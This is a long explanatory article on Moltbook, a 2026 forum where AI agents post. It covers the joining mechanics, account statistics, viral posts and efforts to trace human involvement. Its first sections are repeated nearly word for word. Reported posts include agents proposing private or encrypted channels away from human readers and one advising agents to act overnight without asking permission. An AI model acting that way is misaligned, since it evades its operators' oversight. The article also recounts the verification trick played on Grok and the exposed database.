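# Moltbook, the social network for AI agents launched in January 2026

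## What Moltbook was and how an agent took part

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents write the posts. Its rules allow people only to read them. An agent is a program that uses a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to take actions, such as posting to a site, as well as to answer questions. Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, opened the forum on 28 January 2026. Within ten days it had more than 1.6 million registered accounts. On 10 March, Meta confirmed that it was buying the site. Moltbook was still running in October.

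In Huamani's (2026) *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, Schlicht says he wanted his agent to do more than answer email, so he and the agent coded a site where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind. Relaxing." He has also said that he "didn't write one line of code" and only gave the agent directions, a practice programmers call vibe coding. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* names the agent as Clawd Clawderberg and mentions a human co-founder, Ben Parr.

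Most agents on the site ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants by the programmer Peter Steinberger. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) dates its release to November 2025, when it was called Clawdbot. The AI company Anthropic was unhappy that the name resembled that of its Claude models, so the project became Moltbot, after which Moltbook is named, and then, by 30 January, OpenClaw. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, where it can open files and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, and it relies on a model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini to read and write. Users extend it with "skills", bundles of written instructions that sometimes include scripts. Agents got access to Moltbook through one of these skills.

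Moltbook is laid out like Reddit, and *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) calls it a deliberate clone. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, with names like *todayilearned*, *shitposts* and *humanwatching*, and they can open new ones. Other agents comment in threads and vote posts and comments up or down. Each agent has a running reputation score, called karma, which votes are meant to build. Agents also have profiles and followers, and can send private messages.

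The way agents use Moltbook has no counterpart on Reddit. They act through an API, an interface that takes commands from other software. To post, an agent sends a command containing a title, a text and the name of a submolt. Moltbook receives no other information about how the post was produced. The files that shape an agent's behaviour are on the private machine of its operator, the person who sets up and runs it. Neither the site nor anyone collecting its public posts can open those files, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out. This causes most of the later difficulty in working out who was behind a given post.

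### From one message to a first post

To put an agent on Moltbook, an operator first sent it a one-line instruction, supplied on the home page, to read the site's skill file, skill.md, and follow it. Willison (2026) quoted parts of the file on 30 January in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The file contained commands for downloading four files into the agent's own folders, then for registering an account, reading posts, writing posts and comments, and creating submolts.

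The agent then registered itself with a single API request, which required no password or other credential, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026). It received a link for the operator and an API key, the secret string that lets software act as a given account.

The operator used that link to claim the account by publishing a verification code on X. Zerhoudi and colleagues also describe an email confirmation, as does *Moltbook* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian business magazine Exame. The home page of 30 January listed only the post on X, so the email step may have been added later. Claiming an account connects it to someone's X profile but does not show who or what writes the posts.

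From here the agent could continue without further messages, because OpenClaw has a timer, called the heartbeat, that wakes it at set intervals. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), each heartbeat prompts the model to read a local checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and raise anything that needs attention. The skill file had the agent add an entry to this checklist: if enough time has passed since the last visit to Moltbook, fetch the site's own heartbeat file, follow it, and note the time. During February, the fetched file was an eight-step routine in which the agent looked at the feed and could also comment and write a post.

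The model meets the feed with other text already in front of it. Most important is the persona file, SOUL.md, in which the operator sets the agent's character, beliefs and rules. OpenClaw supplies a template for it, and *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) quotes some of the lines, among them "have opinions" and "private things stay private". Operators can rewrite all of it. There may also be a memory file with notes from earlier sessions, though seldom a full record of what the agent has read. (Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook agents have no persistent memory across sessions. That seems too strong for an agent whose operator keeps such a file.)

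The model can then issue a command to post, comment or vote. If it issues none and has nothing to report to its operator, it answers the heartbeat prompt with a fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw discards without showing the operator. The agent is then idle until the next heartbeat.

### Every thirty minutes or every four hours

Some published accounts put agents' visits 30 minutes apart, and others put them four hours or more apart. Both figures are right, but they refer to different timers and different weeks.

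OpenClaw's timer fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for some users of Anthropic's models. Moltbook's entry in the checklist had a separate condition, which was "every 4+ hours" in Willison's copy of 30 January, so an agent on default settings woke about eight times for each visit to Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Exame found the 30-minute routine still in the site's documentation on 1 October. Schlicht had already described a check about every half-hour in January, which fits OpenClaw's timer but not the instruction file Moltbook provided at the time.

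Agents probably switched to the new interval at different times. An agent that joined in January had copied the four-hour line into its own checklist, so the new interval could take effect only after the agent had fetched the revised file and acted on it. This matters for any study that infers behaviour from the time between posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) treats four hours or more as the schedule throughout, although its data run to 10 February and so include several days under the new instruction.

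Operators could also override the default timing. OpenClaw lets them restrict the heartbeat to certain hours of the day, and it has a separate scheduler for jobs that need to run at exact times.

### Who shapes a post

A person can steer a post, in the sense of influencing what it contains, with very different amounts of effort.

The most direct way for a person to control what an agent posts is to write the post themselves. Anyone with an agent's API key can send the site the same command the agent would send, but with their own text. A journalist from *Wired* got onto the site in its first week by copying the commands. The person didn't have to be the agent's operator, because strangers could obtain keys to other people's agents until the site secured an exposed database at the start of February.

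An operator can instead tell the agent in a chat window to write a Moltbook post about a particular subject. The operator then decides the topic and timing, and the model generates the text. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, was referring to this case when he told Huamani that the site probably mixed human writing, AI writing and "some kind of middle thing" in which a person had guided the topic.

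Operators also shape what an agent posts through settings made in advance. Goyal and colleagues describe the persona file as the operator's main form of control, since the agent carries it into every interaction. If the file describes a prophet, the agent may well post prophecies with nobody at the keyboard. An operator can also schedule a post on a chosen theme every day at nine. A post can therefore reflect human choices even if no person was present when it was made. Exame makes much the same point about automated accounts, saying that automating participation does not make the choice of content independent.

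## What Moltbook was and how an agent took part

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents write the posts and the site's rules allow people only to read. An agent here is a program that uses a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to take actions, such as posting to a site, as well as to answer questions. Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, opened the forum on 28 January 2026. Within ten days it had more than 1.6 million registered accounts. On 10 March, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, confirmed that it was buying the site. Moltbook was still running in October.

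In Huamani's (2026) *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, Schlicht says he wanted his agent to do more than answer email, so he and the agent coded a site where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind. Relaxing." He has said that he "didn't write one line of code" and only gave the agent directions, a practice programmers call vibe coding. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* gives the agent's name as Clawd Clawderberg and lists a human co-founder, Ben Parr.

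Most agents on the site ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants by the programmer Peter Steinberger. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) dates OpenClaw's first appearance, under the name Clawdbot, to November 2025. The AI company Anthropic raised concerns about the name's similarity to Claude, its family of models, so the project became Moltbot and then, by 30 January, OpenClaw. Moltbook is named after Moltbot. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, where it can open files and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, and it uses a model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini to read and write. Users extend it with "skills", bundles of written instructions that sometimes include scripts. Agents got access to Moltbook through one of these skills.

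Moltbook is laid out like Reddit, and *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) calls it a deliberate clone. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, such as *todayilearned*, *shitposts* and *humanwatching*, and can create new ones. They also comment in threads and vote posts and comments up or down. Each agent has a reputation score called karma, which on the Reddit model rises with upvotes. Agents also have profiles and can follow one another and send private messages.

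Moltbook differs from Reddit in how its users take part. Agents act through an API, an interface that takes commands from other software. To post, an agent sends a command containing a title, a text and the name of a submolt, and Moltbook receives nothing else about how the post was produced. The files that shape an agent's behaviour are on the private machine of its operator, the person who sets up and runs it. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that nobody can open these files from Moltbook. This is much of the reason it is hard to work out who was behind a given post.

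### From one message to a first post

An operator who wanted an agent on Moltbook first sent it a one-line instruction from the home page to read Moltbook's skill file, skill.md, and follow it. Willison (2026) quoted parts of that file on 30 January in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The file contained commands for downloading four files into the agent's own folders, followed by commands for registering an account, reading posts, writing posts and comments, and creating submolts.

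The agent then registered itself with a single request to the API, which required no password or other credential, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). It received an API key (the secret string that lets software act as a given account) and a link for the operator.

The operator used that link to claim the account by posting a verification code on X. Zerhoudi and colleagues also describe an email confirmation, as does *Moltbook* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian business magazine Exame. The home page of 30 January listed only the post on X, so the email step may be a later addition. Claiming an account connects it to someone's X profile but doesn't show who or what writes the posts.

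From here the agent could continue without further messages, because OpenClaw has a timer, the heartbeat, that wakes it at set intervals. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), each heartbeat prompts the model to read a local checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and raise anything that needs attention. The skill file had the agent add an entry to this checklist: if enough time has passed since the last visit to Moltbook, fetch the site's own heartbeat file, follow it, and note the time. During February, the fetched file was an eight-step routine in which the agent looked at the feed and might comment or write a post.

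The model meets the feed with other text already in front of it. Most important is the persona file, SOUL.md, in which the operator sets the agent's character, beliefs and rules. OpenClaw supplies a template for it, and *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) quotes some of the lines, among them "have opinions" and "private things stay private". There may also be a memory file with notes from earlier sessions, though seldom a full record of what the agent has read. (Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook agents have no persistent memory across sessions. That seems too strong for an agent whose operator keeps such a file.)

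The model may then issue a command to post, comment or vote. If it doesn't, and it has nothing to report to its operator, it answers the heartbeat prompt with a fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw discards without showing the operator. The agent is then idle until the next heartbeat.

### Every thirty minutes or every four hours

Some published accounts give the interval between agents' visits as 30 minutes, and others give it as four hours or more. Both figures are right, but they refer to different timers and different weeks.

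OpenClaw's timer fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for some users of Anthropic's models. Moltbook's entry in the checklist had a separate condition, which read "every 4+ hours" in Willison's copy of 30 January. An agent on default settings therefore woke about eight times for each visit to Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and concluded that the interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Exame found the 30-minute routine still in the site's documentation in October. In January, Schlicht had already described a check every half-hour or so, which matches OpenClaw's timer but not the file his site was then distributing.

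Agents probably switched to the new interval at different times. An agent that joined in January had copied the four-hour line into its own checklist, and could adopt the new interval only after fetching the revised file and acting on it. This matters for any study that infers behaviour from the spacing of posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) treats four hours or more as the schedule throughout, although its data run to 10 February and so include several days under the new instruction.

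Operators could also override either schedule. OpenClaw lets them restrict the heartbeat to certain hours of the day and has a second scheduler for running jobs at exact times.

### Who shapes a post

A person can steer a post, in the sense of influencing what it contains, with very different amounts of effort.

A person can write an agent's post themselves, because anyone who holds the agent's API key can send the site the same command the agent would send, with their own text. A journalist from *Wired* got onto the site in its first week by copying the commands. Until the site closed an exposed database at the start of February, strangers could obtain the keys to other people's agents, so the person posting did not have to be the agent's operator.

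An operator can instead use a chat window to tell the agent to post on Moltbook about a particular subject. The person then chooses the topic and timing, and the model writes the text. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, told Huamani that the site probably mixed human writing, AI writing and "some kind of middle thing" in which a person had guided the topic.

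Operators can also influence posts through settings made in advance. Goyal and colleagues describe the persona file as the operator's main form of control, since the agent carries it into every interaction. If the file describes a prophet, the agent may well post prophecies with nobody at the keyboard. An operator can also schedule a daily post on a chosen theme. Human choices can therefore shape a post even when no person is present at the moment of posting. Exame makes much the same point about automated accounts, whose operators can still decide the goals and subjects.

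Moltbook's own files also influenced agents, separately from their operators. The skill file suggested ideas for posts, such as sharing something the agent had helped "your human" with that day. Li searched 226,938 posts for this and two similar patterns (life as an AI, and requests for advice on a tricky problem) and matched 5,585 of them, or 2.46%. This figure is best treated as a minimum, because a text pattern catches only posts that follow a suggestion closely. The phrase "my human", which Li also traces to the skill file, was far more common, at 17.2% before the outage of early February. The files also had subtler defaults, such as the submolt *general*, which appeared in every example of a posting command in all 41 archived copies.

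Limits seem to have changed agents' behavior more than suggestions did. On 8 February Moltbook capped new agents at 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents' average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. A heartbeat file rewritten around 1 March included an instruction not to post merely because it had been a while, and daily posts fell by 48%. It is believable that both changes reduced activity, but the size of each effect is less certain. Both figures are before-and-after comparisons from a period when much else on the site was changing. The week before the cap also included a flood of comments, which may have inflated the earlier average, and the March figure rests on four days of data.

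### The puzzle for keeping people out

In February Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a test designed to let machines through and stop people. When a program submits a post, Moltbook sends back a lobster-themed maths problem in garbled text. The post becomes public only if the program returns the answer within a time limit that is long enough for a language model to read the text but generally too short for a person.

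The test can show only that a model was used somewhere in the process. A person can write their own post and submit it with a short script that sends the puzzle to any language model and returns the answer. An operator can also order an agent to post, and the agent will solve the puzzle as it would for any other post.

Zerhoudi and colleagues date the puzzle to 25 February, when a new version of the skill file introduced it, but it was probably in use earlier. Press coverage of it goes back to 18 February, and the researchers' own data already marks posts from the week before 25 February as having passed, failed or pending verification. The share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% in that week to 15.6% in the week after 25 February. The same update loosened the rules on following other agents, so the rise can't be attributed to the puzzle, but there is no sign that the puzzle reduced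 spam.

### Registered, verified and active agents

People cite three different numbers for the size of Moltbook. Registered agents are accounts that a person or program has created, verified agents are accounts that an operator has claimed, and active agents are accounts that researchers have seen post or comment. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) says that claiming is optional, which helps explain why the registered and verified counts now differ so much.

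The figures for registered and verified agents come from Moltbook's own counters. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* gives the registered total at the time of Meta's purchase.

| Date (2026) | Registered | Verified | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 32,912 | not given | Willison |
| 5 February | over 1.6 million | not given | Huamani |
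| March, at the purchase | about 2.8 million | not given | TechRadar |
| 6 June | 2,895,874 | 206,839 | Moltbook's home page |
| 1 October | about 2.92 million | about 214,000 | Exame |

The number of registered accounts is a very poor measure of participation. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. Growth nearly stopped after the first weeks. About 96% of the accounts in the October total already existed when Meta bought the site. Only about 7% of them were verified.

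Counts of active agents are smaller still. Li's data for the first fourteen days include 55,932 agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues observed 120,852 in the 40 days to 9 March, of which 53,809 took at least five actions. *Governance by Design* (2026) compares Yee and Sharma's figure of 90,704 active agents over three weeks with 770,000 registrations, a total reached in about one week. Registrations were much higher by the third week, so the active share was lower than that comparison suggests. By early March, roughly 4% of registered agents had posted or commented where researchers could see it.

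### Chronology

- 28 January 2026: Schlicht opens Moltbook.
- 31 January to 3 February: The news site *404 Media* reports that an open database lets anyone take control of any agent. Moltbook goes offline, resets every API key and restarts on 3 February, and operators have to reconnect their agents. Li puts the outage at about 44 hours but gives its start as 31 January in one place and 1 February in another. Counting back from 3 February favours the later date. Li also records some comments on 2 February, so the exact hours remain unclear.
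- 5 February: Moltbook's instructions shorten the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes.
- February: The reverse CAPTCHA comes into use. In the same month OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hires Steinberger, as Washington Hispanic's *Meta adquirirá Moltbook, la red social para agentes de IA* recounts. OpenClaw stays open source.
- 10 March: Meta confirms the purchase, which the news site Axios had reported first, and does not disclose the price. Schlicht and Parr are to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division, with 16 March as the expected start. In TechRadar's *Meta snaps up AI agent social network Moltbook* a spokesperson singles out the "always-on directory" through which agents connect. Vishal Shah, a Meta executive, describes a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners", a description that fitted about one account in fourteen on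 the June figures. He adds that existing users can keep using the site for now.
- 1 October: Exame collects posts through the public API and finds the site open, with the puzzle still in its posting process and more than 33,000 submolts.

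## The viral posts and the attempts to trace them

Moltbook became famous through screenshots of strange and sometimes menacing posts, which people shared on X over its first weekend and news sites repeated. Most of these were not the site's top posts. On Saturday 31 January, the blogger thezvi listed the top posts in order in *Welcome to Moltbook*. In the first, an agent called Shellraiser asserted its dominance. The second was a test post with no comments, and four of the next six promoted memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies built around a joke.

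The famous posts are a poor sample of Moltbook because human readers picked them, presumably for being startling. It still matters what they contained and who was behind them, because early opinion of the site rested largely on them.

### Six themes that spread

The best-known story is the founding of a religion. On 30 January an operator called rk announced on X that their agent had invented a faith called Crustafarianism overnight. The post, which PC Gamer reproduced, also credited the agent with a website, a theology and 43 prophets by morning. Scott Alexander gave more details in *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, the second of his two long posts about the site on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The founding agent, Memeothy, is the First Prophet. The first 64 agents to join also became prophets, and prophets may add verses to the scripture. According to The Independent's *AI agents create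 new religion and plot to overthrow humans*, the scripture is called The Book of Molt and the religion has five tenets. A message Alexander quotes includes two of them, "Memory is sacred" and "context is consciousness". Both make some technical sense, because an agent carries over only what its files preserve and its model works only from the text it is given.

Other screenshots showed agents discussing how to talk without people reading. In one, an agent suggested that agents create their own language. Another agent, eudaemon_0, campaigned for encrypted messaging safe from "humans watching the feed". Reason (2026) collected some of the reactions, including a *New York Post* headline about bots "plotting humanity's downfall".

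The agent eudaemon_0 also wrote a long post saying "The humans are screenshotting us". According to Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans*, it complained that people were sharing agents' conversations on social media as evidence of an AI conspiracy. People were in fact doing this. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* links the post to the proposals for an "agent-only language", which other agents made after another man's agent found the complaint. In a post quoted in Fortune's (2026) profile of Schlicht, a different agent told the audience, "We are not scary. We are just building."

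Agents began posting about consciousness within hours of the site's opening. On the evening of 28 January, an agent called Dominus published the site's seventh post, "Do AI Assistants Dream of Electric Sheep?" Dominus wrote that it had a memory file, updated its own knowledge and seemed to have preferences, but that its memory reset each session and it couldn't tell whether the preferences were "emergent or programmed". The post ends with the philosophical zombie, a hypothetical being that behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing. Dominus added that the problem "hits different" for an agent that might be the zombie. In *Best Of Moltbook*, his first Astral Codex Ten post about the site, Alexander picked out a similar post by an agent called Pith about running on a different language model, Kimi, which Pith found "sharper" and "more literal".

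In the most hostile of the famous posts, "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", an agent called humans "failures" made of "rot and greed". Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* used the phrase "total purge" in its headline, alongside a warning that some experts thought it a hoax. By the time Hindustan Times wrote about the manifesto, the agent behind it appeared to be gone from the site.

Other posts about "my human" were mostly comic or affectionate. One agent asked how to sell its operator, listing the person's features along with "special offers". Another advised agents to build useful things overnight without asking permission, since the operator could undo them. A third replied that its human had "just greenlit" such a routine.

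### Three screenshots and their sources

Harlan Stewart, the MIRI staff member who suspected a mixture of human and AI writing, tried to trace the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication and posted his results on X. Two led to operators who were marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed a post that, he said, did not exist. According to Reason, the proposal for a new language came from an agent whose operator was selling an app for messages between AI systems, and the missing post was the one proposing private communication.

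This kind of tracing was possible because claimed agents are linked to X profiles, which often show what their owners sell. The method doesn't work for unclaimed agents.

Stewart found a link and a motive for the first two screenshots, but not proof of who wrote the text. He told Field (2026), in the Verge report *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, that the posts seemed to be written or at least directed by people. But an agent that regularly helps build a messaging app has that app in its files, and may well bring up private messaging without being told to. Alexander considered this possibility for eudaemon_0, which recommended a messaging app its own operator had created. He judged it "less a story about AI rebellion than one about excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct human control as well. eudaemon_0 may or may not have been one of Stewart's two cases.

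The missing post may have been faked, since anyone can fake an image without running an agent. It may also have been deleted, because posts and accounts do disappear from Moltbook, as the agent behind the manifesto apparently did. Reason is more careful than Stewart on this point and writes that the post "may have never existed".

Many outlets reported the tracing, but there was only one investigation. On the promotional accounts, Field relies on Stewart's findings and an interview with him. Reason, Live Science and Complex all draw on the same posts on X. 9to5Mac slightly overstated the findings when it wrote that Stewart had looked into the more widely cited posts and found them fake. He had examined a single theme, and two of the three posts he examined were real posts on the site.

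An agent might have asked for a private channel even with no one steering it. Fortune's explainer on the secret-language posts (2026) points out that models train on a lot of human conversation from sites such as Reddit, where people constantly suggest moving to private messages. An agent could be imitating those conversations, without a plot or a marketing campaign behind its request. This explanation is compatible with Stewart's account of the two posts he traced, and it weakens the inference that agents asking for privacy have something to hide.

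Tracing of the other themes is thinner. Nobody seems to have publicly identified who was behind the purge manifesto. What exists is a parallel case. On 1 February the X user @KookCapitalLLC published screenshots of an order to their own agent to post a plan to "overthrow humanity", which The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* reproduced. This makes a human order a very plausible source for the manifesto, though it is evidence about a different post. (Li's timing analysis, which Complex quotes, found no clearly autonomous account at the start of any of six viral themes.)

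### People posting as agents

*Wired* journalist Reece Rogers got onto the site in its first week and posted as an agent. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* calls the practice "AI cosplay". An information security professional later did the same for the trade publication InfoWorld, and Slashdot's *A Security Researcher Went 'Undercover' on Moltbook* excerpts the account. The agents didn't seem to notice a human among them. When the security professional attempted real conversation, they either didn't reply or responded with spam. One bot tried to recruit the visitor to a digital church, and others asked for a cryptocurrency wallet or advertised a marketplace for bots.

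Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who spent that first week testing Moltbook's security, got an agent verified as Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers people on X from its own account. He registered the agent as Grok-1 and received a verification code. He then got the real Grok to repeat the code in a public reply, which Moltbook accepted as proof that Grok's account had claimed the agent. Alexander saw a tender post on Moltbook by a supposed Grok about its love for Musk. He thought it was obviously fake, because Grok lacked the software an agent needs to post there, but he was puzzled by its X verification until someone admitted to the trick. The claim link that Stewart's tracing depends on can therefore be false, at least when the X account belongs to a chatbot that will repeat what people ask it to.

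These demonstrations show that a person could post as an agent, order an agent to post, or pass as someone else's agent, but not how often people did so. Rogers's post would have gone through whether one post in a hundred on the site was human or nearly all of them were.

Stewart's three cases don't show how common human steering was either. He chose them because they were viral and because they shared a subject that people selling messaging apps had a reason to promote, so they probably involved more human steering than average. Even if they had been a random sample and all three counted as human-made, a true share as low as 37% would produce three out of three about one time in twenty. O'Reilly told Field that authorship was "close to impossible to measure". He suspected that people had scripted some of the most viral posts but had not investigated it.

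Alexander argued that people could not have written everything on Moltbook word for word, because too many comments appeared too quickly. He also warned that any particularly interesting post might have started with a person. Both points could be true if people steered most of the famous posts but only a small part of the rest.

### Alexander's checks on operators

Alexander's two tours are useful because he sometimes checked a post against something outside Moltbook. He first checked the style by asking his own agent, running on Claude, to take part. It produced comments much like all the others, so the typical Moltbook style, with its musings on memory and selfhood, did not need a human writer.

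He also looked for the agents' operators. He found that AI-Noon, an agent that commented in Indonesian, belonged to Ainun Najib, who used it for prayer reminders and maths animations. Najib had publicly vouched for his agent's activity, writing on X that it had met another Indonesian's agent on the site and made an introduction. The operator of another agent, one with an embarrassing story, did not confirm the story when asked about it, answering "We don't talk about it".

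Alexander also tried to trace a story that an agent called Emma told in *blesstheirhearts*, his favourite submolt. He was sceptical because Emma placed the events in the previous year, when OpenClaw had barely been released. Other agents doubted the story too. Emma pointed to a Reddit comment by its operator, and Alexander found it. The comment was eight months old, mentioned an assistant named Emma, and appeared in a thread about unexpected ways AI had helped people. It is older than OpenClaw, so the agent on Moltbook, in its current form, could not have done what the story describes. The comment matched the story but did not show how the agent came to tell it. The operator may have put the story in the agent's files or suggested the post. Alexander said he was baffled.

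Some posts failed the check. One agent thanked another for a workflow tip and said it "used to spend weeks" debating software design. Alexander noted that no model could think about such a problem for weeks, and that OpenClaw agents had existed for only a few weeks. He had almost taken the post as a good example of agents learning from each other.

By the second tour he had a more general test: whether agents' posts had real causes and real effects, regardless of whether agents have experiences. If an agent complains about a cryptocurrency project, is it working on one, and does it avoid such projects afterwards? If a religion forbids the use of tools on the Sabbath, do its members stop using tools in their ordinary work? His verdict by this standard was "not too real yet". Agents readily founded movements and projects, but three days in, most of these had no members except the agent that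 had announced them, and a few had one or two others whose promises of help produced nothing.

Crustafarianism was an exception, along with a rival faith called Emergence. Both had lasted three days and attracted dozens of followers or more. Alexander reasoned that the models of the time could manage only tasks that take a person about four hours, so a project that ran for days probably had help. That help could have been a human guiding it directly, a standing instruction to keep working on the religion, or some unusual software. A standing instruction could sit in the persona file, so it seems nobody would have needed to intervene daily. Alexander acknowledged that he was guessing "without conclusive evidence", and that his guess meant disbelieving rk, who described the religion as "self organizing".

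The religion is also less surprising than the headlines suggested. Alexander recalled that language models left to talk to each other had drifted into mystical themes before Moltbook existed, and that two copies of Claude had ended up discussing cosmic bliss. So an agent could have produced most of Crustafarianism's content from a vague prompt, though only rk can know whether the prompt was vague. In June, Hyde (2026) was still asking in *Prophet bots* whether agents could have created the religion themselves.

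To learn what operators usually told their agents, Alexander searched X for people who had revealed their prompts. He found four cases, most of them some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". The sample is tiny, and he pointed out that operators who gave more specific orders might be less willing to admit it. Still, a prompt like "go viral" would explain many of the posts, because it asks the agent for something people will screenshot, even if the operator never chose a religion or a manifesto as the subject.

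### Three agents read closely

The most sustained argument that some early posts deserve to be taken seriously comes from the philosopher Holly Lewis. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, leaves consciousness aside and proposes a property that outsiders can look for in text. A system is autoreflective if it meets four criteria:

- It identifies itself as operating in an environment that acts on it.
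- It can describe parts of its own architecture, rules or limits.
- It reasons from those descriptions to conclusions about its own state.
- It acts on the conclusions and takes the responses back into its own workings.

For contrast, Lewis describes a character bot she made in 2024 on an app called Butterflies and instructed to apply existentialism to itself. It posted pictures of a brooding robot in a beret, then began telling a story about a malevolent AI destroying cities. When she pointed out that it couldn't write even the simplest program, it did not treat this as information about itself.

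For Moltbook she used a public dataset of 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments from 27 January to 8 February, and chose three agents whose timestamps suggest automated posting. She also argued that the agents could not have learned about Moltbook in training, because the major models did not change between the site's opening and 5 February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Accurate remarks about Moltbook before that date must therefore have come from text the agent read while running. This seems right, but such text includes the persona file and anything the operator typed, so the argument does not rule out the operator as the source. More general material, such as the limits of a model's memory or the zombie thought experiment, could still have come from training.

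**Ronin** was a practical agent that claimed to have founded a submolt for builders with the rule "No metaphysics", but it also wrote about memory. It argued that when an agent summarises its history to fit the model's limited working space, it chooses which memories define it, so the technical decision is also one about identity. In another post, it complained that it couldn't decide when to run because its operator's bank account limited its use of a model. It also reported building a system that switched API keys when it hit a limit, which Lewis counts as meeting the fourth criterion. The posts show Ronin's reasoning, but the evidence that it built anything is its own report, and Alexander's workflow example shows the limits of trusting such reports.

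**void_watcher** was active for only about two days. On 31 January alone it posted about 11,000 words, on subjects from cosmology to comparative religion. It also published Moltspeak, an invented language that it said a team of six agents had designed. Moltspeak has four words for "I", including one for the current session, one for the model's weights and one for a self reconstructed from a summary. Three agents commented, and about three minutes later void_watcher posted a separate, relevant reply to each, all within 1.1 seconds, which is too fast for a person to have typed them. Lewis concedes that she can't rule out human typing for the long essays. A person could also have had a model draft the three replies and sent them with a script. void_watcher agreed to improve the language in a version 0.2, but went silent before producing one.

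The third agent is **eudaemon_0**, the one with the messaging app. In eleven days it made 310 posts and 6,224 comments, or about one comment every two and a half minutes. Almost a fifth of the gaps between its comments were under one second, and two comments of more than 700 characters each arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart. The speed shows that software submitted the comments, and the volume makes it very unlikely that a person wrote most of them, although Moltbook later suspended the agent briefly for failing a test meant to catch humans. Neither the speed nor the volume shows who chose the subject. Lewis says that her three agents' machine signatures "rule out human puppeteering". That is fair for posts typed by hand but too strong for steering in general, because this agent wrote mostly about trust and security between agents while its operator was building a product for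 that purpose.

eudaemon_0 did respond to events on the site. On 4 February an agent called SHAKEAI announced that eudaemon_0 had merged with its "Constitutional Core". Six minutes later eudaemon_0 denied it and told readers to check the author field before trusting a post. By Alexander's standard the denial had a real cause, and an operator probably could not have supplied its content through settings chosen in advance.

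Lewis's best evidence that agents influenced each other is eudaemon_0's use of two ideas from AI-Noon. On the morning of 29 January, AI-Noon introduced the Islamic terms *ikhlas*, acting sincerely, and *riya*, acting for show. It also described *isnad*, the chain of narrators by which scholars judge whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. By that evening eudaemon_0 was using the first pair to ask whether it became itself each session or only performed itself. It later used *isnad* as a model for checking who had written and audited a skill before an agent installs it. Lewis argues that the terms persisted because eudaemon_0 had stored them, and she then says that it modified its own memory files. Alexander also noticed that the terms persisted, but guessed that the operator's messaging app might keep other agents' messages permanently in the model's context. The memory files would show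 which explanation is right, but nobody outside has seen them. Lewis's wording also allows that the agent may simply have been rereading its public posts.

The idea then spread well beyond the two agents. Lewis found *isnad* in 4,618 posts and comments by others, of which 1,431 named eudaemon_0, only 34 named AI-Noon, and 69% named neither. The count includes every item containing the word, even repeated copies, so it is a better measure of the word's use than of how many agents adopted the idea. The order of events is still fairly good evidence that vocabulary passed from one agent to another. The vocabulary began with an agent whose operator had built prayer reminders and Sufi teachings into its settings.

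## The open database and what it revealed

Moltbook's most famous posts date from its first four days, when anyone with modest technical skill could read and change the site's database. The security company Wiz and Jamieson O'Reilly, the hacker who got an agent verified as Grok, separately found the fault. The most repeated statistic about Moltbook, that 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million agents, comes from Wiz's report. The figure does not show that people were producing the posts, although many readers took it that way.

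### A public key without access rules

Moltbook kept its accounts, posts, votes and messages in a database on Supabase, a service that hosts databases. When someone opened the site, their browser downloaded code containing the database's address and a key for contacting it. Supabase intends this kind of key to be public, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* compares it to a project identifier.

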